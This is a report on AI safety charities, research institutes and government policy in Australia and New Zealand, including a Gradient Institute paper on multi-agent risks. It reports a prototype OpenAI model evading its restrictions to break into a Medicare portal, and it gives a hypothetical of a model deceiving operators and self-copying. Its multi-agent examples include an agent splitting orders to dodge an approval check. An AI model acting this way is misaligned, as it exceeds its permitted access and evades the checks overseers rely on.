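# AI safety organizations and policy advocacy in Australia and New Zealand

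## What is the AI safety field in Australia and New Zealand, and who belongs to it?

The AI safety field in Australia and New Zealand is a small, loose network of charities, research institutes, university centres, volunteer groups and government units that work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy in late 2025, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). The poll was not a census, but it gives a rough idea of the field's size. No company in either country develops the most capable AI models, so people in the field mostly study systems built overseas, and many spend much of their time trying to persuade governments.

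### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. A few companies make them, mostly American and Chinese. The Australian government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". In *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Piper Alderman pointed out that this description doesn't specify what threshold a law would use, which could be based on the computing power used to make a model, what the model can do, the company's revenue, or something else.

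Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass death or a comparable disaster through misuse or loss of human control. For example, an attacker could use a model to help design a pathogen, or a model could deceive its operators and copy itself onto other computers.

Responsible AI is work on making AI systems in ordinary use fair, reliable, explainable and accountable. For example, a voluntary guide from the National AI Centre, a unit of the Australian industry department, advises businesses to label or watermark content they made with AI.

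Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model, still in training, got around its restrictions and broke into part of an Australian government website. This was an alignment failure because a well-aligned model would have stayed within its restrictions.

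People in the field do not fit neatly under these headings. The Gradient Institute, a nonprofit in Sydney, says its purpose is the safe, responsible and human-centred adoption of AI, which sounds like responsible AI, but it also promotes a national forum on the science of AI safety.

### Why two countries without a frontier developer have such a field

Australians and New Zealanders use AI models made by others. The payroll company ADP found that 44% of Australian workers used AI several times a week, as Dynamic Business reported in November 2026 in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

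They also bear the risks. In the June 2026 incident, the model reached a section containing private files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The incident is therefore weak evidence about catastrophic risk, but it shows that a model can intrude on systems in a country that had no part in building it, and that the government there may hear of the intrusion only when the developer chooses to report it.

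Such a country can still act through regulation, testing, research and diplomacy. In November 2026, the Australian government announced binding rules that would apply to every frontier company that wishes to operate in Australia. According to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*, the AI Safety Institute, the government unit that tests and analyses advanced AI, had already begun safety testing of frontier systems and had research partnerships with the national science agency CSIRO, including on alignment. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' National AI Plan, called Australia a "responsible middle-power" and pointed to its place in an international network of government AI safety institutes, an agreement on AI with Singapore, and technology partnerships with the United Kingdom and South Korea.

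None of this would let the Australian government stop a company from training a dangerous model in California. Its leverage over a company depends on what the company wants from Australia, which may be customers, or land and electricity for data centres. Information Age reported that the government has encouraged companies to train models in Australia partly because it believes this would give it more "access and influence". In October 2026, a parliamentary committee went further and advised that companies should be free to train models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). For companies that train elsewhere, the committee later suggested compliance through the network of safety institutes, which would depend on foreign governments cooperating.

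Advocates also argue that Australia has little time to act. In *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, Greg Sadler, the chief executive of Good Ancestors, wrote that AI could realistically transform society within the next term of government, and that Australia's chance to influence such systems was closing fast. He granted that experts disagree on the timing. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by independent experts, also treats the timing as uncertain. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically. Because institutions and laws take years to build, there is a case for acting early even without a dramatic speed-up, but Sadler's urgency relies on one.

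### How people outside government influence Australian policy

Bills must pass both houses of Australia's federal parliament. The party or coalition with a majority in the House of Representatives governs, and since 2022 that has been the Labor Party under Albanese. Governments rarely have a majority in the Senate, so ministers usually need votes there from either the main opposition (the Liberal and National parties) or the crossbench (the Greens, smaller parties and independents).

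The most open route is a submission, a written argument that any person or group may send to a government consultation or parliamentary inquiry. In September 2024 the Australian Government (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment on its proposed mandatory guardrails, ten legal duties for high-risk AI. *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (Dogan Kosterit, 2026) reports more than 300 responses. Industry respondents stressed the harm to productivity and innovation, and the government later dropped the proposal. A submission takes a small charity little more than staff time, which is why Good Ancestors regularly answers formal inquiries, but it takes an even smaller share of a large company's resources.

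Ministers also pick advisers directly. Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, appointed a temporary AI Expert Group of 12 people to advise on testing, transparency and accountability. One member was Bill Simpson-Young, head of the Gradient Institute, according to the institute's notice *Bill Simpson-Young appointed to AI Expert Group*. Such an appointment brings an outsider into the drafting much earlier than a submission does, but it lasts only as long as the minister wants the advice.

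Parliamentary committees take evidence in public and can question companies and officials. The Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024. Its members included a Labor chair, a Greens deputy chair and the independent senator David Pocock. The committee reported in November 2024 and made 13 recommendations. Two opposition senators dissented, and the Greens and Pocock added their own comments, according to Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024). The Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the report.

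The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had a very different reception. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, both houses appointed it on 20 August 2026. One of its co-chairs, Senator Jonno Duniam, came from the opposition. The committee sent Albanese early advice in a letter on 12 October. Four weeks later the government announced six duties for frontier companies, and Piper Alderman matched each to a recommendation in the letter. This does not prove that the letter caused the policy, since Albanese had promised national AI standards in July and the Medicare incident had since put pressure on him. But the match suggests that committee evidence counts for most when a government has already decided to act and is looking for the details.

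A select committee ends once it has reported, so advocates have to find another forum. An earlier joint committee asked for a permanent joint committee on AI and emerging technologies in its *List of recommendations*, on Parliament's website. The 2026 committee repeated the call for a standing body in its final report. This was one of the 46 recommendations that Piper Alderman reviewed in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

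Crossbenchers have influence through their votes in the Senate, but in the House, where Labor has had a large majority since the 2025 election, their influence comes mainly from asking questions. At a hearing in October 2026, the independent member Kate Chaney asked the Australian Federal Police about the Medicare breach. The police answered in writing that nobody had formally reported a crime and that they had not opened a criminal investigation. A small advocacy group has no power to get such an answer itself, but it can brief a member of parliament who does.

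The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has long handled day-to-day AI policy. It published the National AI Plan and includes the National AI Centre and the Australian AI Safety Institute. Its ministers changed in May 2025, after the election. Husic, who had launched the guardrails proposal with the words "Australians want stronger protections on AI", lost the portfolio. Senator Tim Ayres became Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, with Andrew Charlton as Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy. Advocates had to make their case again, and sent the new ministers a white paper asking for a safety institute and an AI Act, as described in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*. Ayres and Charlton announced the institute that November, but no AI Act followed.

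The industry department no longer handles AI policy alone, so advocates who once needed one good contact there now need several across government. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the new Australian AI Standards. The Department of Home Affairs leads on AI and national security, and other ministers are responsible for privacy, consumer law and automated decisions by federal agencies.

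New Zealand's parliament has a single chamber, elected by proportional representation, so governments usually depend on coalition or support parties. Advocates seek changes to bills through ministers, the governing parties and select committees, since there is no Senate.

### The main bodies

The table lists organizations and government units that were active in 2026. Good Ancestors also leads Australians for AI Safety, a campaign that publishes open letters from experts. Sadler is its spokesperson, and it welcomed the safety institute in November 2025. PauseAI Australia is the local branch of an international movement to halt frontier AI development. Its work in early 2026, as listed on the PauseAI website, included meetings with politicians and business groups, and an event on careers and research that AI Safety Australia & New Zealand helped to host.

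The Gradient Institute promoted the *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026*, a two-day event for researchers, officials and industry that followed a forum in 2024. At the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a university research centre, Fraser (2026) published a commentary in July on the government's safety priorities. Lizzie O'Shea, who chairs the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, discussed existential risk with Sadler in a January episode of Per Capita's podcast *Long Game with Greg Sadler* (2026).

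| Group | Name | Place | Kind of body | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | Good Ancestors | Australia-wide | Charity | Policy submissions, briefings, campaigns |
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | PauseAI Australia | Australia-wide | Branch of an international movement | Lobbying and public campaigns for a pause |
| Technical nonprofits | Gradient Institute | Sydney | Nonprofit research institute | Research, advice to government and companies, training |
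| University groups | ADM+S | Melbourne, with partner universities | Research centre | Research on automated decisions and their social effects |
| Rights and digital-policy groups | Digital Rights Watch | Australia-wide | Nonprofit advocacy group | Advocacy on privacy and digital rights |
| Training and community groups | AI Safety Australia & New Zealand | Both countries | Community organization | Events on AI safety careers and research |
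| Government units | AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Technical unit | Testing and analysis of advanced AI |
| Government units | National AI Centre | Industry department | Advisory unit | Guidance for businesses that adopt AI |
| Government units | Office of AI | Prime Minister's department | Coordinating unit | Design of the Australian AI Standards |
| Government units | CSIRO's Data61 | Several Australian cities | Public research agency | Research on data and AI |
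| Government units | eSafety Commissioner | Australia-wide | Regulator | Enforcement of online safety law |

The table lists many government units and only one organization that covers New Zealand. It leaves out occasional allies such as the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering. Both called for a safety institute before the government agreed to one, according to Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, but AI safety is a small part of their work.

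### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

The last entry concerns a law that requires online services, including AI chatbots, to prevent harm to their users. The law was still awaiting royal assent, the final formal step, in early December 2026, and the duty will begin 12 months after assent, according to Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026).

- November 2023: Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain.
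- May 2024: Australia signs the Seoul Declaration on safe AI.
- September 2024: Husic proposes mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI.
- November 2024: The Senate committee on adopting AI publishes its final report.
- May 2025: Ayres and Charlton take over from Husic.
- November 2025: The government announces the AI Safety Institute.
- December 2025: The National AI Plan drops the guardrails and relies on existing laws.
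- July 2026: Albanese announces the Australian AI Standards and the Office of AI.
- September 2026: OpenAI tells the government about the Medicare portal breach of June.
- 10 November 2026: The government announces binding rules and a regulator for frontier AI.
- Late November 2026: The Joint Select Committee publishes its final report.
- 25 November 2026: Parliament passes the digital duty of care.

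## What does Good Ancestors do, and how does it reach policymakers?

Good Ancestors is an Australian charity that campaigns for policies to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI and pandemics. It spends about 80% of its effort on AI safety, according to its fundraising page on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects. Its legal name is Good Ancestors Policy Ltd, which it also used publicly in its early years.

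In its 2023 submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, Good Ancestors described itself as dedicated to reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. On its home page, the group now first mentions "this century's most challenging problems", but it still invites messages from people who want to prevent existential risks.

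### Staff and money

Greg Sadler, the chief executive, spent 15 years in the Australian public service. He worked on the COVID-19 response, cyber security and counter-terrorism, and was a senior political adviser. He sits on the boards or advisory boards of several charities, including Effective Altruism Australia. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Luke Freeman, the chief operating officer, used to run Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Emily Grundy, a policy officer, previously researched AI governance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

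The group was tiny at first. CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd* (2026), which republishes charity register data, gives figures only for 2023. That year the group took in $695,000, spent $146,000, and had six volunteers and the equivalent of one full-time employee. The Good Ancestors Project Ltd, another charity in the same Melbourne suburb, had revenue of $1.3 million that year. CivicGraph's *The Good Ancestors Project Ltd* (2026) lists it as a separate body with shared directors, so its revenue shouldn't be added to Good Ancestors Policy's.

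Much of the known funding comes from America. Open Philanthropy's *Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* reports two grants totalling $582,000 over two years. Good Ventures, a related foundation, lists one grant of $523,800 over two years. These probably overlap, so adding them could count the same money twice. According to Scene Wiki's *Greg Sadler*, Sadler also received $65,000 from ACX Grants, a programme run by the American blogger Scott Alexander. The British government's AI safety institute also paid for research on new kinds of AI risk.

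Good Ancestors says Australian charity law and a lack of large local donors make it hard to raise money at home. It also says it doesn't want more than half of its funding to come from any one donor. Its 2023 accounts don't name donors, so they don't show whether it keeps to that limit.

### From a policy idea to a minister's office

Good Ancestors first looks for a policy that could make a large difference and a "policy window", meaning conditions that make change possible. A government review of a law can open such a window because officials are already looking for amendments. The group also asks whether it has anything to contribute that others don't.

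It then adapts research, much of it foreign, to Australian law. For example, when the Treasury reviewed consumer law in October 2024, Good Ancestors' *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* argued that the gap between what AI systems can do and how safe they are causes problems for the law's basic concepts. That month a parliamentary committee also began examining a package of cyber security bills, and Good Ancestors' *Cyber Security Legislative Package* argued that the bills had to account for attackers who use AI.

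Good Ancestors campaigns both through the media, churches, unions and other groups, which it calls the "outside game", and through direct contact with politicians and officials, which it calls the "inside game". It also helps members of the public write submissions. Effective Altruism Sydney's *Help Shape Australia's AI Laws* advertised a workshop with Sadler for people who wanted to comment on the mandatory guardrails. Officials have told Good Ancestors that they had heard "similar" ideas from other sources, which the group takes as a sign that the two approaches reinforce each other. It may be right, but an official can also hear what is partly one organization's view from several sources and mistake it for a broad consensus.

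Advocates' private contact with government is usually hidden, but DISR (2026), the industry department, released a year of Good Ancestors' emails under freedom-of-information law. Good Ancestors exchanged them with the office of Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology. After a meeting on 23 July 2025, it sent the office a case for a safety institute that barely mentioned disaster. It wrote that Australia could invent the "airbags and crumple zones of AI", and that companies using AI would want to buy audits from someone other than the supplier of their models.

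In August, Good Ancestors sent officials a "stress test" of existing law. The government and the Productivity Commission, its independent economic adviser, had called for an analysis of gaps in the law, so Good Ancestors asked about 60 experts whether regulators could handle a set of AI threats. The experts concluded that regulators could deal with many of the threats by updating their own rules, but that no regulator was responsible for some risks from general-purpose AI. Nearly three-quarters thought it likely that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would cause either 9 to 40 deaths or $20 million to $200 million in damage a year in Australia. These figures are experts' guesses, but officials could run the scenarios again themselves.

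In November 2025 Good Ancestors and CivAI, an American group that demonstrates how people can misuse AI, held a breakfast demonstration in Parliament House. Charlton came, and according to a later email he said he was keen to hear more from Good Ancestors while the government wrote its National AI Plan. A member of his staff met the group on 20 November. On 24 November Charlton's office asked for a quick conversation, and within three hours Good Ancestors had sent it a quotation praising the idea of an Australian safety institute. The government announced the institute the next day. Australians for AI Safety used a sentence from the quotation in its own press release, under Sadler's name. Good Ancestors clearly had access, but the office also gained an endorsement from a group that often criticized the government.

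### Australians for AI Safety and the 2025 election

Australians for AI Safety began as an open letter. In July 2023 its signatories asked Ed Husic, then the industry minister, to ensure international agreements accounted for longer-term risks and to support more AI safety research at universities. In Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI* (2023), Sadler complained that Husic had dismissed catastrophic harms as "darkly negative". According to Good Ancestors' *Safe and Responsible AI*, Good Ancestors had volunteered its help at the time and Sadler was acting as a spokesperson.

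Good Ancestors and Australians for AI Safety have since become much closer. Good Ancestors led the coordination of the 2025 election campaign described in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, and a year later it coordinated the campaign's letter on synthetic DNA. The two names are therefore not independent sources of support when they appear behind the same request. The signatories do count as separate support, since each of them chose to back the text.

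For the May 2025 election, the campaign published another letter and a scorecard that voters could use to look up candidates' policies. The campaign counted tens of thousands of users, according to its press release *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*, but that figure doesn't show whether the scorecard changed any votes. After the election, the campaign sent its letter to the new minister, Tim Ayres, on his first day in the job.

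Good Ancestors also works with members of parliament outside the governing party. In February 2026 it offered every member and senator a briefing on the *International AI Safety Report*, to which it had contributed. Independent MP Kate Chaney signed the DNA letter that May. This shows that they work together, but isn't evidence that Good Ancestors contributed to her own AI policy paper.

### The white paper for 2025–2028

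Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* sets out what the group wanted from the government elected in May 2025. One of the two arguments it relies on is Sadler's point that Australia has little time to act, because forecasting markets predicted AI with human-like cognitive abilities before the next election and the length of tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling about every seven months.

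The other argument is that Australians are wary of AI and people don't use technology they distrust, so safety measures would speed up adoption and bring economic gains. This argument suited a government that wanted higher productivity. But evidence that distrustful people use AI less doesn't show that a safety institute would make them trust it more. The estimates of the gains are also very imprecise. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* cited an analysis in which AI adoption could be worth anywhere from $45 billion to $600 billion a year by 2030.

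The white paper made six proposals for 2025:

- **A safety institute**, to build expertise inside the country, assess risks, develop tools and help Australia's neighbours.
- **An AI Act**, to give companies clarity about their duties. The government could define "high-risk" AI in regulations, which are easier to change than an act.
- **A more specific safety standard.** Australia's voluntary standard consisted of general principles, and Good Ancestors wanted it to give detailed guidance for advanced systems.
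- **Recruitment of Australian experts working overseas** to the government's expert panel, because many of the people with relevant experience had left.
- **A bid to host an international AI summit**, to bring the agenda back to safety.
- **Investment in computing infrastructure**, to make use of Australia's clean energy.

In its July 2025 email to Charlton's office, Good Ancestors explained how the AI Act could work. The act would contain only a short duty requiring companies that develop or deploy AI to follow best-practice safety standards. The standards would be in regulations, which a minister or regulator could update as the technology and international practice changed. Australia already regulates aircraft and car design in roughly this way. Good Ancestors hoped that other middle powers would adopt the same standards, leading to a treaty like the Chicago Convention, which governs international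 civil aviation.

The white paper's longer-term ideas are more radical, including a global treaty that would cap the capability of AI systems, share the benefits and prevent AI companies from becoming more powerful than countries. A cap on capability goes much further than an institute that tests models, and it seems somewhat at odds with a proposal to invest in computing infrastructure. Good Ancestors could reasonably answer that a country with computing power has more say in such a treaty.

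### The synthetic DNA campaign

Scientists can order custom DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. They use it to develop vaccines and improve crops, but someone could also use it to build a pathogen. Many companies therefore screen orders by comparing each sequence with known dangerous ones and checking the customer's identity if they find a match. Australian import rules don't require screening, so a buyer can order from a company that doesn't screen.

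Good Ancestors had worked on this gap long before its letter. Its *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* records that, in evidence to the 2024 Senate inquiry, it asked the government to use import permits to require screening. It raised the idea again with Charlton's office on 20 November 2025 and suggested wording for the National AI Plan in which the government would announce mandatory screening of all imported synthetic DNA.

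On 4 May 2026, Good Ancestors sent an open letter to Julie Collins, the agriculture minister. The signatories argued that lack of knowledge used to be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, and that AI had lowered it. They said attackers would still need physical material, so the border was a good place to stop them. They cited a test in which an AI model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, and a survey that found safeguards on only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. Researchers had also used AI to design new viruses.

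This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A model that can answer questions about an experiment won't necessarily enable a novice to perform it. The AI-designed viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people. The letter makes that clear, but the press release, EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026), refers only to "viruses not seen in nature". Still, the case for screening doesn't depend much on how far AI helps, because screening would also stop an attacker who already had the knowledge. It is also cheap, since suppliers screen orders by computer before shipping and large suppliers already do so.

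The legal argument was that the government needed no new law. Under the Biosecurity Act 2015, the Director of Biosecurity can attach conditions to import permits through a system called BICON. Australia's stated policy is to keep biosecurity risk very low, and the signatories argued that unscreened DNA no longer met that standard. They also quoted the government's own position back to it: the National AI Plan makes each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. They asked for three things:

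1. Every import permit for synthetic DNA or RNA should require a supplier that screens orders and checks customers who ask for dangerous sequences.
2. Officials should give priority to higher-risk applicants when they carry out an existing background check, the "fit and proper person test", and should publish criteria for its use.
3. The agriculture department should review the whole system with the Institute, industry and others. The review should cover DNA made inside Australia, including on benchtop machines, which import permits can't reach.

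More than 125 people signed the letter, according to the covering email. They included the philosopher Toby Ord, Cassidy Nelson of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, several Australian biosecurity academics and an employee of the AI company Anthropic. Other signatories included the chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, three people from Good Ancestors, at least four from PauseAI Australia, and teachers, students and retirees. The letter's authority comes from the specialists, and the total number of signatures reflects the campaign's reach more than expert opinion.

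Officials were already discussing the same problem. According to a heavily redacted record dated 30 January 2026, released by the Department of Home Affairs, the agriculture department told other agencies that established DNA companies were very good at screening but that falling costs had brought in new companies. This supports the letter's account of the gap. But the department also raised education as a less burdensome alternative to regulation, which suggests Collins's own officials may not have favoured a compulsory rule.

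DISR's file contains no reply from Collins, but that doesn't show she ignored the letter, because any reply would more likely be in her own department's files. The file also contains no evidence that she imposed the condition.

### Criticism of its priorities

One early donor on Manifund gave Good Ancestors $5,000 but wondered whether Australian policy matters much for catastrophic risk, and thought the group might close anyway. In favor of giving, the donor argued that most money for this kind of work goes to America and Britain, that a few people can have more effect in a smaller country, and that other governments sometimes copy Australia, as when plain tobacco packaging began there and spread to more than 20 countries. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because tobacco companies sell packets in every country that regulates them, while an AI company can withhold a model or train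 it elsewhere.

In the dispute over copyright, AI companies say they are reluctant to train models in Australia because they would need licences for copyrighted material. In The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), Sadler proposed a permit that would let companies train models without the risk of copyright claims. In return, they would pay a fee, let rights holders opt out and meet the government's expectations for data centres. Sadler also proposed that the government separately finance a fund for Australian creators, modelled on its payments to authors whose books are in public libraries.

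Good Ancestors knew that this was an odd position for a group that usually wants tighter rules. In March 2026 one of its staff told Charlton's office that it was "a slightly uncomfortable landing for us", but that the companies had the stronger arguments overall if the government dealt with the main risks. It reasoned that companies would train their models somewhere regardless, and that hosting them would give Australia leverage. That leverage reduces catastrophic risk only if the government is prepared to use it, even when a company threatens to leave.

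The group also promoted a YouGov poll of 1,511 voters. *New polling shows a majority of Australians back copyright reform* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that 61% supported new arrangements that would allow AI training and still support creators, while 15% wanted to keep the current law. The question offered both benefits together, so the result doesn't show how many people would accept the change if creators got less than they expected.

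In July 2026, 22 rights holders' organizations wrote to the prime minister to oppose both parts of Sadler's scheme, an "AI Training Permit" and a public benefit fund. According to IMPF (2026), a music publishers' association that signed the letter, they considered the scheme a text-and-data-mining exception under another name. Such an exception lets companies copy works for computer analysis without permission. Good Ancestors had answered this objection in June, when it told Charlton's office that its scheme, unlike such an exception, would make companies pay and accept conditions. Both descriptions are partly right, because companies would have had obligations but would no longer have needed a licence from each rights holder.

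### Which outcomes can be traced to its work?

Good Ancestors' copyright campaign shows that meetings with policymakers are poor evidence of influence over their decisions. Charlton's office met the group in May 2026 and then introduced it to the attorney-general's office, which handles copyright. Good Ancestors had also joined the government's reference group on copyright and AI. Despite this access, the government ruled out copyright exemptions for AI that July, as Morrow (2026) reported in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*.

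The emails show that Good Ancestors' advocacy on synthetic DNA had a small but direct effect. On the evening of the 20 November 2025 meeting, Charlton's adviser wrote that they had "followed up with the Department" about the issue. The National AI Plan, published within weeks, mentioned a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI, which Good Ancestors was pleased to see. But the group existed before the meeting, as Good Ancestors had told the adviser. The advocacy may have helped keep the subject in the plan, but the plan left out the commitment to mandatory screening that Good Ancestors had drafted.

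Good Ancestors more plausibly played a role in creating the Institute, because it supplied a detailed proposal written with the Gradient Institute, though business groups and academics also wanted such a body. The binding rules of November 2026 have something in common with the AI Act that Good Ancestors had sought. But they followed the breach of the Medicare portal, and the government had rejected an AI Act a year earlier while in regular contact with the group.

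On its Manifund page, Good Ancestors also says it persuaded the government to change a fund's rules so that grants could go to work on global catastrophic risks, and that it won specific recommendations in government reviews. ACX Grants likewise credited an earlier grant recipient and his team with "significant victories" on pandemic preparedness, tax deductions for charities and AI safety. Neither Good Ancestors nor ACX Grants describes the decisions in enough detail for an outsider to check them. Good Ancestors says it can't make all of its evidence public, which is believable for a group that works with ministers' offices in private, but donors have to take much of its record on trust.

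## What does the Gradient Institute do, and how does it work with government?

The Gradient Institute is a research organization and registered charity at the University of Sydney. It studies the risks of AI systems, advises organizations that use them and writes guidance, often on commission for the Australian government. It reaches officials mainly by doing technical work they want, unlike Good Ancestors, which relies mainly on campaigning.

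### People and income

Gradient started in 2019. Its foundation members are the University of Sydney and IAG, Australia's largest general insurer, which has given it grants ever since, according to Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report*. Bill Simpson-Young, who served on Ed Husic's AI Expert Group, is a co-founder and the chief executive, and Tiberio Caetano is the chief scientist. CivicGraph's *GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD* lists revenue of $2.0 million, the equivalent of seven full-time staff, and 20 volunteers.

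Part of that revenue comes from the federal government. *What does GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD do for the Australian Government?*, a web page that compiles contract data, lists 21 contracts between 2020 and 2026, together worth about $1.8 million. That averages roughly $260,000 a year, or about an eighth of Gradient's revenue. The total is uncertain, because CivicGraph puts the value of Gradient's contracts at only $1.0 million. The government's share has probably grown, since Gradient also received a $270,000 federal grant in 2025–26.

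Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for Gradient's AI training for not-for-profits and for a public education programme that began in January 2026. Gradient also advises IAG and the Commonwealth Bank. Gradient sells no AI products and has no shareholders. Simpson-Young wrote that it works "at a deliberate distance from lobbying" and from the industry's competing interests, but some of its money comes from companies that make or use the systems it studies. Its impact report doesn't show how much money came from each funder, so outsiders can't judge how much Gradient depends on any one of them.

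### From fairness to frontier risk

Gradient first worked mainly on fairness in automated decisions, such as whether an insurer's pricing model treats some customers unfairly. It still does this kind of work and is a partner in a university research project on socially responsible insurance.

Gradient Institute had begun to turn to frontier AI by July 2023, when it responded to the industry department's discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. The paper proposed matching controls to levels of risk. Gradient Institute replied that this approach would produce controls poorly suited to particular uses of AI, and that the paper neither acknowledged nor addressed the new risks to public safety from frontier models.

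Gradient wanted the government to handle the two problems separately. It said regulators should apply existing laws to ordinary uses of AI, explain those laws to businesses and update them where necessary. For frontier models, it wanted Australia to lead international work on standards and agreements. It also wanted the government to create a body with technical expertise to help regulators, advise ministers, and write and perhaps enforce rules for frontier developers.

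Gradient's advice on ordinary uses was close to the position the government reached in December 2025, when it dropped the mandatory guardrails. The technical body Gradient proposed resembles the AI Safety Institute, although the power to enforce rules fits better with the regulator announced in November 2026. Gradient kept asking for such a body, including in its September 2025 reply to the Productivity Commission. Over those two years it made four submissions on the subject, wrote a paper with Good Ancestors and took part in a joint presentation to the department. It acknowledges that many other organizations also contributed to the government's decision.

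### Why a group of safe agents can be unsafe

Companies have begun to use several AI agents together. For example, an HR agent might ask an IT agent to create an account for a new employee and a finance agent to set up payroll.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) examines what can go wrong when one organization controls all the agents in a system. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded the work as part of Australia's contribution to international cooperation on AI safety. In the department's announcement, co-author Caetano summed up the paper's argument, saying that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

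The reason is that each agent acts on what the others produce, but usually sees only part of the task and is bad at judging whether another agent's output is reliable. Other agents can therefore build on an early mistake. Agents also change their behaviour in response to one another, so testing each agent alone can't show how the group will behave after many exchanges.

Reid and colleagues described six ways in which such groups fail, and illustrated each with an invented case.

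In a **cascading reliability failure**, one agent's error spreads to others. For example, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent books overtime at the factory, and a logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks. Every agent after the first does its job correctly, given the number it received. A person would probably notice that the number was absurd, but AI models can excel at a hard task and still fail at a related easy one.

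**Communication failures** can happen without any factual error. For example, during a power cut, an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. When they all switch on their appliances, the substation fails again.

Agents also need some theory of mind, the ability to work out what information other agents have and what they will do. For example, one agent in a shop's system predicts a 300% surge in demand for old games consoles. A second agent orders huge numbers of them, assuming the price will stay the same, while a third raises the price by 250%, so customers stop buying just as the stock arrives.

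With **mixed motives**, unlike in that case, someone has given the agents conflicting goals. For example, one agent is told to keep products in stock, and another is told to limit the cash tied up in stock. The second agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. This differs from the other cases because the agents cause the failure by doing what they were told to do well.

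**Conformity bias** is the tendency of agents to agree with one another. For example, one agent on a panel planning a product launch argues early and confidently for social media advertising. The others elaborate on the idea instead of challenging it, and the final plan leaves out trade shows and business partnerships that would have suited the product better.

**Monoculture collapse** looks similar but has a different cause. For example, a bank uses five fraud-detection agents built on the same AI model. Criminals find a wording that the model always misclassifies, so all five agents approve the transactions with high confidence. Hiding the agents' votes from one another would help against conformity but wouldn't help here, because these agents make the same mistake even if they never communicate.

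### What agreement between three agents is worth

To see how much a monoculture matters, suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote and each is wrong 10% of the time.

If the three agents' errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases, and all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases, compared with 10% for a single agent. If the agents are always wrong at the same time, the majority is also wrong in 10% of cases, and the company gains nothing from the second and third agents.

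The difference is even larger when all three agree. A unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 times if errors are independent, but if errors are shared, every answer is unanimous and one in ten is wrong. A manager who sees only three matching answers can't tell whether the errors are independent or shared.

Real AI models fall somewhere in between. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026), an explainer on monocultures, cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If each had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time. The 60% figure can't be used directly in the calculation above, because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong on the same question. But the study also found that the largest and most accurate models had the most strongly correlated errors,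 so buying better models, even from different suppliers, won't by itself solve the problem.

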